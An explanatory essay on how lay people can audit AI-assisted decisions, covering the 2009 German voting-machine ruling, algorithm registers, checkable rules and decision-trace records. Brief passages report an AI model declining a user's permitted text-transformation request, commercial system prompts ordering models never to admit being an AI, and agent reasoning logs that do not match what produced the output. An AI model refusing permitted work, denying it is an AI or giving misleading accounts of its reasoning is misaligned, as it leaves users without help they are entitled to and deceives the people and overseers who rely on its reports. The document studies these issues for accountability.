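# Can ordinary citizens audit AI-assisted systems? How to check a decision and what its record must contain

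## What an audit is, and what checking without special training means

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and whom the police look at more closely. An AI-assisted system is a procedure in which software that learns from data, or a language model, contributes to a decision, and people may contribute too. The term covers the whole procedure, including the applicant's form, the clerk who enters the figures in a database, the software, the official who signs and the letter that goes out. Errors can occur at any of these points.

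An audit is an independent check, based on evidence, of whether a system meets a standard fixed beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it similarly. Independence comes in degrees. An internal audit is done by an organisation's own staff, and Verma and colleagues report that the general public does not find such audits credible, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the organisation. An external audit is done by someone who neither built nor runs the system. Fixing the standard beforehand prevents the auditor from inventing a rule after seeing the result and the operator from picking one that the system happens to meet. The standard is often a stated principle, meaning a rule, policy or value that the operator says its decisions follow.

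Auditability is the set of features of a system and its records that make such a check possible. For a person whose application has failed, the most important feature is usually the decision trace, the record linking one decision to its inputs, the software and rules applied, and the people who acted.

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability, which are easily confused with it. A system is transparent if information about its design, data and use is available. It is explainable if people can understand how it arrives at its outputs. Neither property guarantees that anyone can audit the system. For example, a city could publish all its software but keep no record of which version ran on the day it turned down a particular family, and then nobody could check that refusal.

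Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company behind it keeps the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared scores with what defendants later did. They found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The company disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues present COMPAS as a failure of auditability. That seems right for individual defendants, who could not check their own scores. It is less clear for the pattern across many defendants, because outsiders audited that without seeing the formula.

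### Rules, scores and language models

How hard it is to check a decision depends a good deal on what kind of software contributed to it. Suppose a city pays a housing grant.

The simplest component is a written rule run by software, such as one that refuses any household whose income is above a published limit. Someone who has the rule and the income figure can redo the step by hand.

A statistical score is a number that software calculates from many features of a case, using weights derived from past cases. The city might use one to estimate how likely an application is to contain mistakes. Redoing the calculation requires the weights and some skill. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the score may be a poor estimate, and a single case will rarely show whether it is.

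A language model is software that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. The city might use one to summarise the letters that applicants attach. A language model has no formula that a person could work through, and it may summarise the same letter somewhat differently the next time. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot get at the training data of commercial models and that providers restrict access to the models themselves. Reading the summary next to the letter is still a useful and very easy check. It will show if the model left out a sentence about a disability, though not why.

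So written rules are not always easier to check than systems that learn. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) reviewed two state laws on automated data analysis by the police, it warned that self-learning systems can drift away from their human programming and become harder and harder to scrutinise. But it also observed that rigidly programmed software can be so complex that neither its users nor the people affected can follow it. Someone who can check a single income limit may be unable to follow several hundred rules that draw on a dozen databases.

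### Four questions an audit can ask

Suppose the city refuses a household because its income is too high, and someone wants to audit the refusal. There are four different things to find out:

- Was this decision made under the stated principles?
- Is the record true?
- Does the system behave acceptably over many cases?
- Are the principles themselves acceptable?

A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on any other. The decision trace may show that the system followed the rule by refusing an applicant whose recorded income was above the limit, even though the clerk had typed in the wrong income. Every refusal may prove correct when checked, while the score sends applications from one district to a slower queue, which nobody will notice by reading files one at a time. A system may also pass all of these checks with an income limit so low that hardly anyone in need qualifies.

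That last problem is political. A computer scientist has no more authority than the applicant to decide where the limit should lie, although both would want to know how many households each possible limit would exclude. Verma and colleagues instead sort audits by the source of the standard, into ethical, legal and technical ones. The two schemes are compatible, because an auditor can ask if a decision followed the principles when the principle is a statute or a promise on the city's website.

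### The German voting-machine judgment

Courts have seldom had to say what a check by untrained people must consist of. The fullest answer among German rulings is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). It concerns software that only had to add up votes and was much simpler than a language model.

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper. Each machine stored the votes on a removable memory module, then added them up and printed the totals when the polls closed. It kept no paper record of individual votes.

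Officials had checked the machines beforehand. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national institute for measurement, examined sample machines, and the Interior Ministry approved the model. The manufacturer, Nedap, then declared that each machine it delivered was identical to the approved sample. When members of the public asked for the test reports, the ministry refused, citing Nedap's business secrets.

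Two citizens objected to the election. The ministry answered that anyone in the polling station could watch who went in to vote, compare the number of voters with the number of votes on the machine, and see the printed result. It conceded that no single safeguard was proof against fraud, but said that testing, seals, secure storage and local organisation together gave very broad protection. The Bundestag rejected the objections in December 2006 and added that, as technology advances, one may presume that a system works if it has passed a special examination before use.

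The court disagreed, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It derived this from the constitutional principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Through elections, the people transfer power to their representatives, and in a republic the citizens themselves must oversee that transfer. The court also reasoned that fraud with paper ballots on any significant scale takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one faulty or doctored program can falsify the votes on every machine that runs it.

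The judgment requires that voters be able to see that the machine has recorded their vote unaltered, at least as the basis for a later recount. A message on a screen is not enough, and neither is comparing totals. If 600 people vote and the machine reports 600 votes, the matching totals don't show whether 50 votes moved from one party to another. Rereading the memory module only brings up the same stored votes, so if the machine stored them wrongly, the recount will be wrong too.

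The court held that official testing could not replace citizens' own checks. The tests took place long before election day, and only specialists can judge them. The court also held that well-founded trust in an election comes from citizens' own ability to verify it, which an official's assurance cannot give them, however careful it is. For the same reason, publishing the test reports, or even the source code (the program text that engineers write), would make no major contribution to the control that the constitution requires, so even complete transparency would not have made these machines constitutional.

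The court also heard evidence that the machines were easy to tamper with. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, described tests on a closely related Dutch model in which a person with brief training could swap the chip holding the software in under five minutes. The ministry thought the club was asking too much of technical security, and the court did not need to settle the dispute. The club also argued that stronger technical protection makes a system more complex and so leaves even fewer people able to examine it, an argument that applies well beyond voting.

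What would have been acceptable is an independent record, meaning evidence of the same facts kept outside the system under audit. The court gave examples. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect before casting it, and officials could then collect the slips. Or voters could mark an ordinary ballot paper that a scanner reads. In either case a citizen can check the result without understanding the program at all. (Such paper also makes statistical election audits possible, which check a sample of ballots against the reported result.)

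The court did not decide whether some technical method other than a second record could also satisfy the constitution, whether the Nedap machines met the official construction guidelines, or whether the ministry should have released the test reports. It accepted that parliament may make exceptions for strong reasons. Postal voting is one such exception, because it lets more people take part even though nobody can watch the ballot being marked. The court found that faster results and fewer spoiled ballots did not justify giving up the check.

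The court struck down the regulation governing the machines but left in place the statute permitting them. *Voting machines* (2022), a page from the Federal Returning Officer, who oversees federal elections, states that the judgment is not a fundamental ban on voting computers. The court also let the 2005 result stand, because there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and it gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in office. The machines were unconstitutional because citizens could not have found out whether they had miscounted votes, even though nobody had shown that they did.

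### The case for leaving it to experts

Outside elections, most people never check the things they depend on. Shareholders do not count the stock in the warehouse, and passengers do not inspect the engines. They rely on trained auditors and engineers, and they are probably right to, because a specialist will find faults that an amateur would miss. An amateur's check can even do harm if it makes people feel safe about something nobody competent has examined. Requiring every essential step to be simple enough for anyone to follow would also rule out some systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. On this view, citizens need only good reason to trust the people who understand the system, and licences, professional liability and the threat of dismissal can supply it.

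The Bundestag's presumption in favour of examined machines was an argument of this kind. The court replied that the duty of parliament and government to run a proper election cannot by itself make the result legitimate, because the electorate has to be able to satisfy itself that the transfer of power was lawful. To put the point more bluntly than the court did, official experts answer to a government that owes its position to elections, so their word is weakest on whether an election was properly run, a problem that does not arise when they vouch for an aircraft engine.

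The ruling therefore covers only elections, and the same court has accepted expert checking in other fields. A driver fined 105 euros for speeding complained that the measuring device had kept no raw data, so he could not have his own expert re-examine the measurement. In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint, finding no adequately argued breach of his right to a fair procedure. For such fines, it is generally enough that the PTB, the institute that had examined the voting machines, has approved the device type. A trial court has to look further only if there are concrete signs of an error. The driver could ask for information the authority already held, but he had not shown that the state must create data for his defence.

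That approach has a difficulty, since concrete signs of an error are hard to find when the data that might contain them no longer exist. The constitutional court of the state of Saarland had taken the driver's side of this argument in 2019, ruling that a fair defence can require devices to store the raw data if there is no other reliable means of defence. The driver's lawyer also told the federal judges that later experiments had shown measuring errors in this model, and that raw data might have revealed them sooner.

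In the case on police data analysis, the Federal Constitutional Court also relied on specialists, assigning oversight mainly to data protection officers, who may use random checks. It required written reasons each time the police run an analysis. People whose data is analysed usually do not know it, so they could hardly check the analysis themselves.

A refused housing grant is more like the speeding fine than the election. It is one of many routine administrative decisions, and the 2009 judgment gives the applicant no right to a system that lay people can check, so any case for that standard has to rest on other grounds. The comparison with company accounts is also limited, because financial auditors have settled methods and recognised qualifications. According to Verma and colleagues, AI auditors still lack shared measures and training programmes, and they often lack legal protection if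 a company sues them. Leaving the checking to experts only works where they have the access and independence to do it.

### Three levels of preparation

"Without special expert knowledge" can mean different levels of preparation, and German polling stations provide examples of three.

Some checks need no preparation. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Election observation*, anybody may watch in a polling station until the board has established the result, without registering or having the right to vote. Guidance for the February 2025 election (Federal Returning Officer, 2025) allowed boards that felt obstructed to keep observers a metre or two away, but the count had to remain observable. Observers cannot, however, demand a recount that evening.

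Other checks need a short briefing, here meaning instruction that takes no more than an afternoon and assumes no prior knowledge. Poll workers, for example, check voters against the register, count the ballots and write the record of the result. The City of Beckum's *Documents at the ballot box*, written for volunteers in the western German town, says that they need no special prior knowledge and can learn what they need in an optional course. For the 2025 election, the Federal Returning Officer (2025) also offered three videos, whose topics include the count and the paperwork.

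Professional skill means years of study or practice in a field such as computing, statistics or law. The PTB's engineers had it, and so did the two experts the court heard. One spoke about how far examining the machines later could uncover tampering, and the other about how to check before an election that each machine's software matched the approved sample.

A lay auditor is a member of the public who audits without training in computing, statistics or law, either with no preparation or after a short briefing. The levels describe tasks more than people. A statistician may be a beginner in housing law, and a tenant who has filled in the grant form four times may know better than any engineer which box people misread. The level a task requires also depends on the system's design. Counting 600 paper ballots takes a short briefing at most, and a bystander can follow the count. When a Nedap machine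 counted 600 votes, nobody in the polling station, including the officials in charge, could tell whether it had counted them correctly.

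## Turning stated principles into statements that can be checked

To check a decision, an auditor first has to know what the operator promised. For example, an imaginary city grants housing aid to households of three whose income, averaged over three months, is at most 2,100 euros. Applicants send in their payslips. A language model reads them and fills in the amounts, software calculates the average and compares it with the limit, and an official signs the decision.

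One household in this city earned 2,050 euros in March, 2,080 in April and 2,140 in May. The average, 2,090 euros, is under the limit, so the city should pay, even though the May income is above it. If the model misreads the May payslip as 2,410 euros, the average rises to 2,180 and the software refuses the application. That refusal would break a promise to aid every household under the limit, but not a promise that the software would apply the limit to every application.

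### Where an operator's principles are found

The statute or by-law that creates the grant has the most authority, and anyone can usually read it. It will contain the limit, but probably nothing about blurred payslips. Internal guidelines cover such details, and the city may not publish them.

A public algorithm register is an open list of the algorithms that authorities use. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022. By June 2026 it held 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Britain's central government departments must now use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the template is meant mainly for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public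 directly. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, counts 125 published records.

A lay auditor can learn from a good register entry that a system exists, who runs it and what it is for. The most useful field is the legal basis, because it leads back to the statute, but few registers have one. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 entries covering 72 countries and sorted their contents into 23 fields. Only the French and Dutch registers had a field for the legal basis. They found a field for appeals only in the US inventory, although an early British template, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, also had one. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in each field for only 55% of entries on average.

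Empty fields are easy to find in the Dutch Algorithm Register too. One entry, last changed in June 2025, describes a system that automatically processes simple declarations from residents after checking their address and the data they attach. The entry classes the system as "impactful", but its impact assessment field is blank.

Many systems are never registered. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen in which more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Also in 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found only 5% of 433 central government AI systems in the register, according to DataGuidance's legal news summary, *Netherlands*. Not all of the 433 had to be registered, and the register has grown a lot since. Still, a lay auditor can't conclude from a missing entry that a city has no such system. Other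 countries may have no register to search, since only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems (*Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026).

A legal duty to publish does not guarantee useful disclosure either. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. Many are hard to find or uninformative, according to a notice from the Australian research centre ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found that the statements differ substantially in what they disclose.

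Peljto and colleagues point out that the body that writes a register entry is typically the one that uses the system, and that nobody has to verify the entry. An entry is therefore good evidence of what the operator promised but weak evidence that it kept the promise. Registration may still do some good inside the authority. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in the form made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was.

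An impact assessment is a document in which an authority works out whom a system could harm and how to prevent that harm, ideally before using the system. The Dutch government's standard form is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. A lay auditor should look in the assessment for specific commitments, such as having an official compare every refusal with the original payslips. Few of these assessments are easy to find. In Nieuwenhuizen's study, only 5% of Dutch register entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

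If the city bought its language model from a developer, the developer's documents also matter. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is usually a longer report on the tests and safeguards for the model as released. Either document might show that nobody tested the model on photographed payslips, but it won't contain the city's rules, and judging the test results often takes professional skill. Peljto and colleagues note that the Dutch register standard has no field for attaching a model card. The card may also lack detail, because AI developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, according to Verma and colleagues.

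Some developers also publish behaviour documents, which set out how their language models should act, such as the Model Spec (OpenAI) and Claude's Constitution (Anthropic). These contain general principles, such as honesty, that apply whether the model is reading payslips or writing poems. Models do not always follow them. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues audited 16 models from six developers against their developers' published documents. Anthropic's models adhered best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's Constitution.

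The last source is the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a language model before it receives any user's material. The city's prompt might tell the model to copy the net amount from each payslip and to mark illegible ones as unclear. The system prompt is the closest document to a working rule for the model, but operators rarely disclose it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept in *AISPA* that secrecy is partly legitimate, because it makes attacks harder and protects design work, but they want independent auditors to see the prompts.

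### Rewriting a precise rule

A checkable statement is a stated principle rewritten so that evidence could show it was broken. To write one, the auditor must name the decision, the condition, the evidence that would show a breach, and the error the operator may make without breaching it.

For the income limit, the decision is whether to grant housing aid to a household of three. The condition needs three more details before it can be checked: whether "income" means gross or net pay, whether the three months run back from the application or from the decision, and whether a teenager's weekend wages count. The auditor copies any answers the by-law gives. For the rest, the auditor has to ask the city and write down its reply before opening any files. In the invented city, income means the net pay of everyone in the household over the three calendar months before the application.

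The evidence of a breach would be a refusal letter that gives income as the reason, together with payslips that average 2,100 euros or less. It matters that the payslips come from the applicant, because the city's database would contain the misread 2,410 euros and anyone who checked the refusal against it would find nothing wrong.

The tolerated error for a single refusal is zero. A household with an average income of exactly 2,100 euros qualifies, and one cent more disqualifies it. Zero would be unrealistic for the model's reading of thousands of payslips, so the city might tolerate one wrong amount in 200. The city must state this tolerance separately, because a low overall error rate does not justify refusing a household whose payslip the model misread.

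The first statement is: "The city does not refuse aid on grounds of income to a household of three whose net pay, averaged over the three calendar months before the application, is at most 2,100 euros." A person can check it without preparation, using three payslips, a letter and a calculator.

A simple way to test the wording is to give two people the same few made-up cases and see if they reach the same verdicts. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test in which several language models apply the same written rules to real conversations. Disagreement points to ambiguous rules. The test needs models from different companies, because models of one family share biases and may agree even when the rules are unclear. Two clerks from the same office would be a poor test for a similar reason.

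### What "treat applicants fairly" could mean

Suppose the city's website also promises to treat applicants fairly. The decision is the same as before, but "fairly" can mean several things, and checking each meaning requires different evidence.

| Reading of "fairly" | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| The same rule for everyone | The city used another limit, or an extra check, for some applicants |
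| Equal approval rates | The share of applications approved differs between districts |
| Equal protection from wrong refusals | The share of eligible households refused differs between districts |
| Equally reliable refusals | The share of refusals that are wrong differs between districts |

These readings conflict even in a simple case. Suppose 100 households apply in the north of the city and 100 in the south, and 80 of the northern households and 40 of the southern ones are eligible. If the city applies the income limit without error, it approves 80% of applications in the north and 40% in the south. To approve 60 in each district, it would have to turn away 20 eligible households in the north and pay 20 ineligible ones in the south.

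Mistakes produce another conflict. Suppose the city refuses every ineligible household and, because of misread payslips, also refuses one in ten eligible households in each district. Eligible households then face the same risk of being refused in both districts. But 8 of the 28 refusals in the north are wrong (29%), compared with 4 of the 64 in the south (6%). The dispute over COMPAS was of this kind. ProPublica cited figures on people who did not reoffend, and the company responded that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants.

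It is up to the council or a court to decide which reading of the principle is right, because more data would not settle it. Anti-discrimination law may already rule out some readings. If nobody has decided, an auditor can still report which readings the city meets and which it doesn't.

It can be reasonable to leave some principles vague, because no council can list every hardship in advance and an official told to "consider individual circumstances" needs room to judge. Part of such a principle can still be turned into a statement that can be checked, for example that if an applicant's letter mentions a disability, the written decision must address it. Checking this would catch an official who ignored the letter, but not one who read it and judged badly.

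### Conflicts and gaps in behaviour documents

Researchers have looked for these problems systematically in the behaviour documents of language models, which are long, public and often revised. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models turn them into more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

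Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec as it stood in 2025. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests they had answered most alike and on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The requests were designed to cause trouble, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into a conflict in the rules.

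The judges had trouble too, with any two of them agreeing on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the document. In one case, the model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in teenage slang and emojis. One judge approved, citing a passage that lets the model push back politely against requests that go against the user's interests. Another found a violation because the document allows users to have their own texts transformed.

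Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that this evidence is indirect. Models may disagree because their makers trained them differently, and nobody will notice a contradiction that all models resolve in the same way. They examined the text itself, in its August 2026 version, and split it into 405 rules, each with a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do). Their format covers two parts of a checkable statement, the decision and the condition, but not the evidence or the tolerated error.

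They grouped related rules and had a language model search each group five times for contradictions. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, argue that no behaviour could satisfy both, and show that no exception elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict. The model reported 13 contradictions. Two human reviewers confirmed five, and OpenAI has begun internal discussions about them.

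In one of the five, a developer asks for only the translation of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand. One rule requires the bare translation, and another requires the model to point out false premises. Another confirmed case seems weaker. A parent who has put a child at risk asks to be told that she is not a bad mother. One rule allows polite reassurance, and the other forbids flattery. But a model that doesn't offer reassurance breaks neither rule, so this is hardly a contradiction by the paper's own definition.

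Xie and colleagues tried the shortcut of giving a model the whole document in one prompt and asking for inconsistencies. The model reported 16, and human reviewers rejected them all. It had often overlooked an exception nearby. Someone who pastes the city's guidelines into a chatbot and asks for contradictions should expect similar errors, and should read the surrounding paragraphs before complaining.

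If an operator's principles permit both granting and refusing in the same case, the auditor can't find a breach whatever the evidence. If they forbid both, every decision is a breach, and the auditor learns nothing from the finding about how the official acted. In both situations, the result depends on which passage someone chooses to quote. The city could have this problem if it promised every refused applicant full reasons while its guidelines told staff never to mention fraud checks.

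Ranking the sources resolves some conflicts. The Model Spec has five levels of authority, and Xie and colleagues compared only rules on the same level, because higher levels override lower ones. In a city, a statute likewise overrides an internal guideline. The auditor can report any remaining conflict as a finding without examining any decisions. Such a conflict need not prevent the auditor from checking other rules. Five conflicts among 405 rules leave most of the Model Spec unaffected, and the income limit can still be checked even if the fairness promise is muddled.

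### Tools for reading rules and system prompts

Finding and reading all these documents is a lot of work for one person. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a website built for this task. It holds 3,653 documents on AI, including bills, city policies and national strategies, and users can upload others. A language model answers questions about the documents, with citations that open the cited passage.

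Gaikwad and colleagues first tested how well the system finds relevant passages. On 360 questions where it had to find the right documents itself, it retrieved an average of 83% of the relevant passages, against 80.5% for the best simpler method. On a separate test with the documents fixed in advance, it retrieved 99%. Neither figure measures whether the answers were correct.

They also watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 work through two bills that were new to them. For each bill, participants read alone for three minutes, explored it with the AI for nine, and then answered questions without the AI. When asked what they would change, they mostly asked how the provisions would work in practice. One asked how a law on hiring software defined AI, and another asked what would happen to certain data after a 60-day retention period. Questions like these can be turned into checkable statements, and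 the only preparation participants needed to ask them was a demonstration of the website. However, everyone used the AI, so they might have noticed the same gaps without it.

The citations made participants trust the answers more, but participants rarely opened them to check. One praised the citations as a way to cross-check the sources, then added, "I have not checked the sources here." A tenant who looks up the income limit this way should open both the cited passage and the definition of income.

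Lin and colleagues' AISPA is a method for auditing system prompts sentence by sentence. Auditors mark instructions as protective or problematic for users on eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. Lin and colleagues applied it to leaked or disclosed prompts from 88 commercial products, which they took from public collections. All but one product had at least one protective instruction, and 21 covered all eight dimensions. But 34 had at least one instruction that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI.

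A language model proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions, keeping a "problematic" label only if all three agreed. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether lay readers could do the same, although many of the quoted instructions are in plain English.

The method also excludes instructions that a product needs to work, because Lin and colleagues treat those as design choices. In the housing case, it would exclude the line that specifies which payslip figure the model should copy. If that line had "gross" where the by-law has "net", the city would refuse many eligible households, and a tenant with both texts could quickly spot the mistake.

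## What the record of a decision must contain

A checkable statement is useful only if there are facts to check it against. For a past decision, most of those facts have to come from the decision trace, and the operator must have saved them when the decision was made.

Suppose a second household of three applies to the invented city for housing aid in June. Its payslips for March, April and May show 2,050, 2,050 and 2,170 euros, an average of 2,090 euros, so the household qualifies. But the language model reads 2,170 as 2,710, the software calculates an average of 2,270 and refuses the claim, and an official signs the refusal. A full trace of this decision would have twelve fields. The last column gives the audit question that each field is needed to answer properly.

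| Field | Entry in this case | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Images of three payslips: 2,050, 2,050 and 2,170 euros | Is the record true? |
| Values extracted from them | 2,050, 2,050 and 2,710 euros | Is the record true? |
| Software and model version | Payslip reader 4.1, grant software 12.3 | Is the system acceptable over many cases? |
| Instructions given to the model | Copy the net amount from each payslip; mark illegible amounts as unclear | Did the decision follow the principles? |
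| Rule version | Limit of 2,100 euros for three people, in force since 1 January | Did the decision follow the principles? |
| Intermediate outputs | Average income of 2,270 euros | Did the decision follow the principles? |
| Sources and tools consulted | Population register: three people at this address | Is the record true? |
| Final output | Refusal, with the full text of the letter | Did the decision follow the principles? |
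| Human changes, with reasons | None | Is the system acceptable over many cases? |
| Times | Application 8 June, 14:02; reading of payslips 14:03; signature 11 June, 09:31 | Did the decision follow the principles? |
| Responsible persons | The official who signed; the manager who approved reader 4.1 | Is the record true? |
| Principle relied on | By-law, section 4: aid for households of three with average net pay of at most 2,100 euros | Did the decision follow the principles, and are they acceptable? |

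### Finding the misread payslip

With this trace, anyone can find the mistake without preparation, by comparing the May payslip with the figure the model extracted from it, so the record must contain both.

If the city deletes the images once the model has read them, perhaps to protect applicants' privacy, an auditor could check every remaining line of the trace and find nothing wrong. The figures 2,050, 2,050 and 2,710 do average 2,270, which is over the limit, so the refusal looks correct.

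If the city keeps the images but not the extracted figures, an auditor can work out that the household qualified and the refusal was wrong, but not what caused the error. The model may have misread a payslip, or the software may have applied an old limit of 2,050 euros, and each fault would have affected different households. Even a record of the 2,270 euro average would not identify the cause. That average implies that the software counted 540 euros more than the payslips show, and the extra could be a misreading or a teenager's wages. The city counts everyone's pay, so the refusal would be right if the extra was a teenager's wages.

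The applicants can use their own payslips to challenge a refusal, but someone auditing a hundred refusals from outside usually has only the records the city kept.

### The other fields

The model version matters most after someone finds a mistake. If reader 4.1 confused two digits once, the city should recheck everyone whose payslips that version read, and it can find them only if each trace includes the version number. The instructions would help a reviewer find a different fault, such as a mix-up of gross and net pay.

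The date of the application determines which three months count and which limit applies. The sources matter because the city may not have taken every fact from the applicant. If the population register did not yet list a new baby, the software would have treated the family as a household of two.

"None" under human changes means only that the official left the result alone, and they may never have looked at the payslips. Recorded times can help show whether they did, since an official who signed forty refusals in ten minutes can hardly have compared each one with the documents. The record also needs names, so that someone can answer questions about the entries. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named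 reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

If the record left out the principle the city relied on, an auditor would have to guess why the city refused, and the city could choose a convenient reason afterwards. Recording the principle also lets outsiders count how many households each rule excludes.

### Published schemes

Engineers already log a great deal, but in separate places. The machine-learning software logs its predictions, the rule software logs the rules it applied, and neither log may show that an official later changed the result. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a single record for each decision, the Decision Event Schema. It has six groups of fields:

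- **context**: the inputs, their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision
- **logic**: the rules and models applied, how the software combined them, and the final output
- **boundary**: the other systems that supplied results or will use them
- **quality indicators**: confidence scores, and whether data was missing or old
- **human override**: the original and changed results, and who changed them, when and why
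- **time**: a timestamp, a sequence number, and links between entries that make later changes detectable

Solozobov designed each group to counter one way in which records decay in use. The override group, for instance, should keep staff from changing results so routinely that nobody reviews the changes. Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered models, rules, connections between systems and human oversight together.

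The schema has room for most of the twelve fields in the housing trace, but it has no separate field for the instructions given to a language model or for the principle in words. It requires only ten entries, none of which is an input. The smallest valid record of the housing refusal would hold a few identifying and version numbers, the kind of decision, the time, the word "refused", a note that nobody had overridden the software, and some data for detecting changes. Nobody could tell from these entries that the payslip had been misread. The record would not have to name the official who signed, because the schema requires a name only if a person makes the decision or overrides the software.

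Such short records are for routine decisions in very fast systems. Solozobov recommends fuller records for systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. But even full records store personal inputs as hashes by default. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file or a number to identify it. Someone who has the original file can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can read a payslip from its hash. An auditor who had only hashes of the May payslip and the extracted figure could not tell whether the system had read the payslip correctly.

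*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that follows the model instead of the individual decision. It is a running list of events such as training, testing, release and changes to the model's instructions or settings, together with human decisions, such as who approved a release, for what purpose, and why. The paper gives the example of an invented bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got this advice. Similarly, in the housing case, the trail would show who approved reader 4.1 and on the basis of which tests, but not necessarily that it had read 2,710.

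AI agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, need longer records. An agent in the housing office might look up the family in the register, email an employer about a missing payslip and then draft the refusal. Under emerging practice among developers and regulators, the log should contain each action with its details and result, as well as the agent's plans, including those it rejected. Auditors should treat the logged reasoning with some caution, because it does not always match what produced the output.

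All of these approaches call for recording times, the identity of the system that acted, and human decisions with reasons, and for protecting the record against unnoticed changes. They differ more on how to handle content. The practice for agents is to capture inputs and outputs, whereas Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to prefer metadata (data about a text, such as when someone sent it) to the text itself, and Solozobov's schema hashes personal data. The last two therefore leave out by default the content that a lay auditor would find most useful.

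This makes sense given their intended readers. Solozobov writes for engineers and regulators, and Ojewale and colleagues write for developers, professional auditors and regulators. The practice for agents does include a log that users can read, but in a housing office the user is the official. None of them provides a version for the person whose application failed. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version of their trail, but they leave the study of how auditors would use one to future research.

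### Running the model again

If someone complains, the city can reproduce only part of the procedure from the saved payslips and model version. Software that averages three numbers and compares the result with a limit will give the same answer every time.

A language model may not give the same output when it is run again on the same input. It usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from several likely ones, to a degree that depends on its settings. Even with the randomness switched off, the output can change because of small rounding differences, which arise because the servers process many requests together and do not always do the arithmetic in the same order. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since June. If the city runs the model again in October and it reads 2,170, that does not prove it read 2,170 in June, so the city has to save the original output.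 Police software that discards the AI-written first draft of a report creates the same problem.

Repeating the reading is still a useful test of the model. If the current version misreads the May payslip three times in twenty, other households are probably at risk of similar errors.

Even a perfect replay may not show whether a decision was appropriate. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a later paper by Solozobov, gives the example of a bank whose software scores a payment at 0.72 for risk of fraud. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. Rerunning the software would return 0.72 and let the payment through again. To judge the decision, an auditor would also need to know whether the model was suitable for such payments and why the bank had set the threshold at 0.75.

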